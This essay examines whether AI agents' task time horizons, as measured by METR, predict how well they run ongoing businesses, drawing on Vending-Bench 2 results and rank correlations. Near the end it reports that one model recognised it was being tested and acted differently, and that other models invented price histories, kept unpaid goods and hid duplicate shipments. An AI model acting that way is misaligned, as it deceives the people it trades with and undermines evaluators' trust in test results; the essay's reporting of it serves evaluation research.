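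The human baseline also changes with experience. If the human manager improved steadily from $20 to $26 a day over the first year, the agent's horizon at 80% would fall from 350 days to about 263, even though the agent itself had not changed. Researchers would therefore have to say whether they compared the agent with a new hire or with someone who had run the shop for nine years.

A business can also stay profitable for months while losing regular customers. Researchers could therefore set separate thresholds for customers, stock and unpaid bills, and stop timing as soon as the business misses one of them.

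### When there is no finite horizon

If performance is steady, the useful measure is how good it is, because it has no endpoint. METR makes the same point about its expenditure horizon. If agents' returns keep pace with people's as budgets grow, there is no crossing point, so METR would instead report how much each 1% improvement costs with an agent.

For the shop, the level could be average profit, the number of open faults or the owner's hours per week. The invented agent has, on average, 0.36 fixable faults open at any time. With repairs every six months, its expected profit averages about $26 a day indefinitely, before the cost of repairs. A long horizon would add nothing useful to these figures.

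Average earnings don't show the risk of ruin, though. The shop can earn an average of $26 a day for as long as it stays open and still have an even chance of closing within two years. The owner needs to know both the average and the yearly chance of ruin.

It is also hard to show that performance is steady. If daily profit falls by four cents each day, weekly profit is only about $8 lower after a month, which is too little to detect amid normal variation of $200. The same decline would cut profit nearly in half within a year.

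Steady performance can also be poor. In MerchantBench, a program following simple rules never stopped checking its shop, but it finished with only 11% of the assets that people did. It could presumably have continued for nine years. By some definitions, it would have an infinite horizon despite its poor results.

#### Would a fully capable agent have an infinite horizon?

Kwa says there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. The argument is presumably that an agent able to do everything people can do would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. METR's formula would then give no finite 50% horizon, because any finite horizon implies a success rate below half on longer tasks. For time horizons to go from hours to infinity in a finite number of years, they have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

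This argument works best if we judge the agent relative to people, because people fail at long projects too. Suppose half of all human attempts at a certain kind of year-long project fail. An agent exactly as good as people would then have a 50% horizon of about a year on those projects if we measured only its success rate. Its horizon would be infinite if we defined it as the project length at which people start to do better than the agent.

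The same distinction applies to roles. Even a very good human manager has some chance each year of making a mistake that closes the shop, so the median time to ruin is finite for people and for agents that match them. Measures that compare agents with people, however, would become infinite.

Even if the argument is right, it leaves open when time horizons will start to grow faster. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, one number sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing that number can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating the number.

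### How well the candidates describe a role

A role horizon should not require an artificial endpoint, since the role has none. It should include runs that stop before the agent fails. It should reflect quiet neglect as well as collapse, because a shop can stay open while its manager ignores it. It should also be reported with the amount of supervision the agent had.

| Candidate | Origin | No artificial endpoint | Uses unfinished runs | Registers quiet neglect | States supervision |
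|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task | Published for human jobs | No | Does not use runs | Only in the early version | Indirectly |
| First lasting failure | Adapted from engineering | Yes | Yes | If it counts as a fault | No |
| Time between needed interventions | Published for robots | Yes | Yes | If the minimum standard covers it | Yes |
| Point where people overtake | Published for optimization problems | Yes | As a lower limit | If it lowers the score | No |
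| Share of a manager's performance | Adapted from robotics and human baselines | Yes | Yes | If it lowers performance | No |
| Steady level | Published for optimization problems | Yes | Yes, if really steady | If it lowers the level | No |

None of these six is a published measure for AI agents in ongoing roles. All of them would have to be adapted, including those that come from published work.

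Detecting quiet neglect is the hardest demand to meet. An agent running a shop might answer every email and pay every bill but stop looking for new products. A count of faults would miss this because the agent makes no identifiable mistake. The agent might not ask for help either, and the owner might have no reason to step in. Comparing the shop with one run by an attentive person would reveal the neglect once sales began to fall behind. This is a good reason to prefer measuring the agent's performance as a share of a human's, despite the cost of paying people to run the other shops.

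That measure does not capture supervision, but researchers can hold supervision fixed and report it alongside the result. They could allow the owner one hour a week and record everything the owner does in that time. The human manager should get the same hour of the owner's time, or the comparison would favour the agent. METR's expenditure horizon avoids this problem by comparing an agent alone with a person alone, but METR acknowledges that people and agents together may do better than either.

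### Kwa's three-year question

Kwa left open whether a three-year time horizon would mean three years' work with a manager's usual feedback or without it. The answer matters because most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

In the shop, these two readings give very different results for the same agent. With the owner's help, 90% of faults get fixed and the median time to a lasting fault is 35 days. If the owner goes away and the agent can fix only half of its faults, the median falls to seven days. An owner planning a long holiday needs the seven-day figure, but neither figure is the agent's true horizon, because each describes a different arrangement.

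"Three years" is also ambiguous because METR's horizons measure human working time. At 167 hours to a month, three years comes to about 6,000 hours. The shop's ten half-hour tasks take five hours a day, so 6,000 hours would last about three years and four months. In a shop that needs only ten minutes of work a day, they would last nearly a century. An owner therefore couldn't use a three-year time horizon to work out how many years an agent could stay in charge.

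Researchers could make the question answerable by specifying the conditions. For example, they might predict that with one hour of review a week, half of the shops run by a particular agent would stay above 80% of a human manager's profit for three years. That prediction would be clear but slow to test.

A shorter test with more shops would help only if the risk of failure were constant. In that case, about six shops in 100 should fall below the threshold in the first three months, and researchers could estimate the three-year result from those failures. But in the example of gradual decline, expected profit stays above the threshold for 350 days and then drops below it. The agent could pass the three-month test in nearly every shop and still fail in most of them during the second year.

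## Whether task horizons predict results in ongoing roles

METR can estimate a model's time horizon in a few weeks, much faster than a three-year trial in a real shop. If time horizons predict how well agents do in ongoing roles, a shop owner could rely on the estimate instead of running the trial. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a test predicts later outcomes.

A test can predict performance in work it doesn't resemble. Reading letters off a chart is nothing like driving, but it helps identify people who shouldn't drive. So even if Witkin is right that METR's tasks are contrived, time horizons could still predict results in a shop. The only way to find out is to compare models' horizons with their shop results.

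### What a proper test needs

To test whether task horizons predict results in roles, researchers would have to measure the same models in the same scaffolds on both. When METR changed the software that runs its agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from nine minutes to six, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Some of the difference was chance, but GPT-4o did significantly better in the old setup. Scaffolds can matter even more in a role. In MerchantBench, the simulated online shop, a better scaffold nearly tripled one model's final assets.

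The test would also need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between horizons and results, and about 85 models if the correlation were 0.3. Several versions of one company's model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they probably share strengths and weaknesses.

Finally, the horizon has to add something to what the owner already knows. A model's release date is free information, and benchmarks give a rough idea of its general capability. Researchers could fit an equation such as

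result = *a* + *b* × log₂(horizon) + *c* × release date + *d* × general capability

and check whether *b* is clearly above zero. If it isn't, the horizon tells the owner nothing beyond the other two.

There is some reason to expect a small *b*. Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon* reports that Epoch AI's general capability index accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's horizons. A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, also suggests that horizons may add little information beyond plain benchmark accuracy.

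However, an index can predict horizons well across a wide range of models and still predict them poorly among similar ones. Epoch AI's index predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimates were about 4, 6.6 and 5.3 hours respectively, so Gemini 3 Pro had the longest predicted horizon but the shortest estimated one. The horizon therefore contains some information that the index lacks, though part of the difference is noise.

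### Six models with both scores

Public data allow only a small test. The table lists six models that have both a METR horizon and a balance in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. Most of the balances come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard or from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, which summarises an earlier version of it. TechRadar reported the balance for GPT-5.2.

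| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Rank | Final balance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 | $8,018 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 h 18 min | 2 | $9,619 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 3 | $3,591 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 4 | $5,940 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 5 | $6,144 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 6 | $5,478 | 5 |

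A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, the calculation for this table is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.54

This is a moderate correlation, but with six models it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, and shuffling the balances at random would produce a correlation at least this high about 15% of the time.

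Ranking the models by horizon puts ten of the 15 possible pairs in the right order. These include all eight pairs that match one of the two models with horizons above 11 hours against one of the other four, but only two of the remaining seven pairs. GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the mismatch. Its horizon is 66% longer than Gemini 3 Pro's, but it finished the year with 34% less money. Without GPT-5.2, the correlation would be 0.80.

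Small changes to the horizons can also change the correlation. METR first published horizons for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, and the values in the table may not include its March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the horizons of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex by 14%, GPT-5.4 would have a longer horizon than either, and the correlation would rise to 0.77.

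The order of the top two models is doubtful on both measures. When METR used only tasks it had never made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those problems. METR also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and without Sol the correlation would be only 0.30. Sol's final balance was $1,602 higher than that of Opus 4.6, but Andon Labs gives margins of about $1,350 on each balance. If those are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about $1,900, which is more than the difference itself.

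The comparison also has other weaknesses as a test. METR and Andon Labs used different scaffolds, and four of the six models come from OpenAI. Andon Labs lists 63 models, so a larger comparison is possible, but METR doesn't measure every model. In May, it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which made $10,937 and $7,524 in the simulation. Adding old models would enlarge the sample but make it harder to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the release date.

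### Two scores that rise with time

Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so any two measures of AI models will probably correlate if the models were released over a long enough period. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record balances in Vending-Bench 2. The line rises by $822 a month and accounts for 95% of the variation.

If the logarithms of record horizons followed the date just as closely, the correlation between record horizons and record balances would have to be at least 0.90. This would be true even if every model that beat the trend on one measure fell below it on the other. A high correlation over several years therefore wouldn't show that horizons predict balances any better than the date does.

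In the six-model table, the calendar actually does better. The rank correlation between release month and final balance is 0.84, compared with 0.54 for the horizon. A partial correlation removes the influence of the release month from both scores:

*ρ*(horizon, balance | month) = (0.54 − 0.41 × 0.84) / √((1 − 0.41²)(1 − 0.84²)) ≈ 0.4

Here 0.41 is the correlation between horizon and release month. The partial correlation of 0.4 is estimated from only six models, so the true value could easily be zero or much higher.

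One comparison supports the idea that task horizons predict results in ongoing roles. Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 and earned roughly $2,000 more than either. A later release date can't explain its lead, because it came out in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex and a month before GPT-5.4. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from essentially one model.

### How well horizons transfer between kinds of work

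METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds evidence from bounded tasks outside software. It applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, maths contests and computer use, using scores others had published instead of running the models again.

Many benchmarks publish only one overall score, which isn't enough to fit a curve with two adjustable numbers. METR handled these by assuming that success falls with task length about as steeply as in its own tasks (a *β* of 0.6), then finding the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people take a median of 112 seconds on tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and the best systems scored a little over 40%. If every task took people 112 seconds, a score of 40% would imply a horizon of about 70 seconds. The assumed slope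 makes such estimates rough, especially when the horizon is far from the tasks' length.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain it examined, but an agent's level in one domain did not reliably predict its level in another. Agents that used computers visually seem to have had trouble with basic actions, since the developers of OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. In a more extreme example from a later post, METR's Thomas Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its horizon on METR's software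 tasks was about two hours.

A role usually combines several kinds of work. If the gap of 40 to 100 times still held, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes for clicking through a wholesaler's website. One such weak skill could hold back the whole shop, though the owner could avoid the problem by choosing suppliers that take orders by email.

Self-driving is the closest of these examples to an ongoing role, because a car has to keep handling whatever comes up. METR didn't need task lengths for it, because engineers can directly measure the average time between failures. It was also the slowest to improve, at about 0.6 doublings a year. This is weak evidence about ongoing roles, since it comes from one company's cars, whose progress depends on cameras and road data as well as on reasoning. Still, self-driving is the only domain measured by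 time between failures, and fast progress on tasks would have been a more misleading guide to it than to the other domains.

METR warns that its choice of domains may be too favourable, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to learn. These benchmarks leave out most of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

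#### When bigger jobs aren't harder

A horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR found that this relationship is weak for some kinds of work. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps, since the questions stay about the same length.

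The number of months an agent has been in charge of a role may be as poor a guide to difficulty as the length of a video. The second year of running a shop, for example, isn't necessarily harder than the first.

Price also failed as a measure of difficulty. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark that OpenAI built from more than 1,400 freelance software jobs on Upwork, with total payouts of over $1 million. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes two kinds of job in it. In coding jobs, which range from small bug fixes to a feature worth $32,000, the agent writes code that is graded by tests experienced engineers have checked. In management jobs, the agent chooses among other people's proposals and passes if it picks the one the original manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, which would have earned it about $403,000.

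METR reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with the price range of the job. This is surprising because clients presumably pay more for work that takes longer, which one would expect to be harder. Kwa returned to the question months later and still didn't know why. Perhaps clients pay for urgency or for knowledge that a model already has. METR concludes that a "task value horizon" would mean little here and that it is better to report how much a model earns, as Vending-Bench 2 already does by reporting a balance.

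The management score is also weak evidence about managing, because choosing the best of several written proposals is a bounded task with a known answer, and an agent could choose correctly some of the time by guessing.

### Does one ability explain both scores?

The best argument that task horizons predict results in ongoing roles is that tasks and roles draw on the same general ability. To debug a complex program for hours, an agent has to remember what it has tried, recognise when a plan has failed and recover from its mistakes. An agent running a shop has to do the same. According to Andon Labs, the best models in Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate all year without getting worse, which seems to be the same steadiness that helps on long tasks. Epoch AI's index supports this view, since one general score wouldn't predict horizons so well if each skill developed separately.

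Andon Labs also says that the best models get good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers. None of METR's tasks requires an agent to negotiate, so a model that programs very well but accepts the first quote would have a long time horizon and still make little profit.

Recent results suggest that this difference matters. When Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on chains of coding requests, Claude Opus 5.5 failed less often than GPT-6 Astra, whether or not the code already contained mistakes. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Astra made $15,515 in Vending-Bench 2, while Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Opus 5.5 also made less than the older Opus 5, which finished with $11,182. Astra beat Opus 5.5 in the simulated coffee trade as well, so its lead isn't limited to the vending simulation.

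Some failures in long simulations also have no equivalent in a bounded task. Shi and colleagues found agents that gradually stopped acting or relied for months on a false belief in their notes. A task that takes an agent an hour ends before either problem can do much harm.

A model's score can also be affected by recognising that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench 2. It recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it came 12th. Its suspicions were partly justified, since Andon Labs designed the suppliers to cheat and fail.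 The same model might order more boldly in a real shop, so its low rank may be weak evidence of how well it would do there.

A model's honesty also affects its balance. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get discounts, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers. A time horizon can't predict whether a model will act this way. If horizons predicted balances poorly, that could be partly because balances are a flawed measure of how well a model performs the role.

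On present evidence, a general ability probably explains why much stronger models do better at both bounded tasks and ongoing roles, while particular skills and habits decide the order of models that are close together. This fits the six-model table, where time horizons predicted results well when they differed by a lot and badly when they didn't. Confirming this explanation would take a few dozen models.

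### Order, direction and level

A horizon could predict which of two agents will run a shop better, whether agents in general are getting better at running shops, or how well a particular agent will do. These predictions need different evidence, and a measure can succeed at one and fail at the others.

For a shop owner choosing between two current models, their time horizons are weak evidence of which would do the job better. The owner would learn more from a trial in a simulated shop, provided the trial penalised cheating.

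As time horizons have grown, results in ongoing roles have also improved. In Vending-Bench 2, the balance rose about 2.8 times in ten months, from $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But METR's trend doesn't predict how fast these results will improve. Horizons that double every 131 days would grow fivefold in ten months, while balances have grown linearly, by $822 a month. At that rate, doubling Astra's result would take 19 months. Reaching the $63,000 that Andon Labs considers a good year would take nearly five years, during which horizons would double more than 13 times. Neither trend is likely to hold for that long, so there is no reliable way to convert one into the other.

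Time horizons are least useful for predicting a model's level of performance in an ongoing role. About half the time, Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take people 12 hours, but knowing this wouldn't have helped anyone predict that it would make only about 13% of what Andon Labs considers possible with a vending machine.

Even a simulated shop is a poor predictor of how much money a real one will make. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, turned $500 into $7,204 over a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. Luna's real shop in San Francisco had lost about $40,000 by September. Its rent is $7,500 a month, more than the model earned in the entire simulation.
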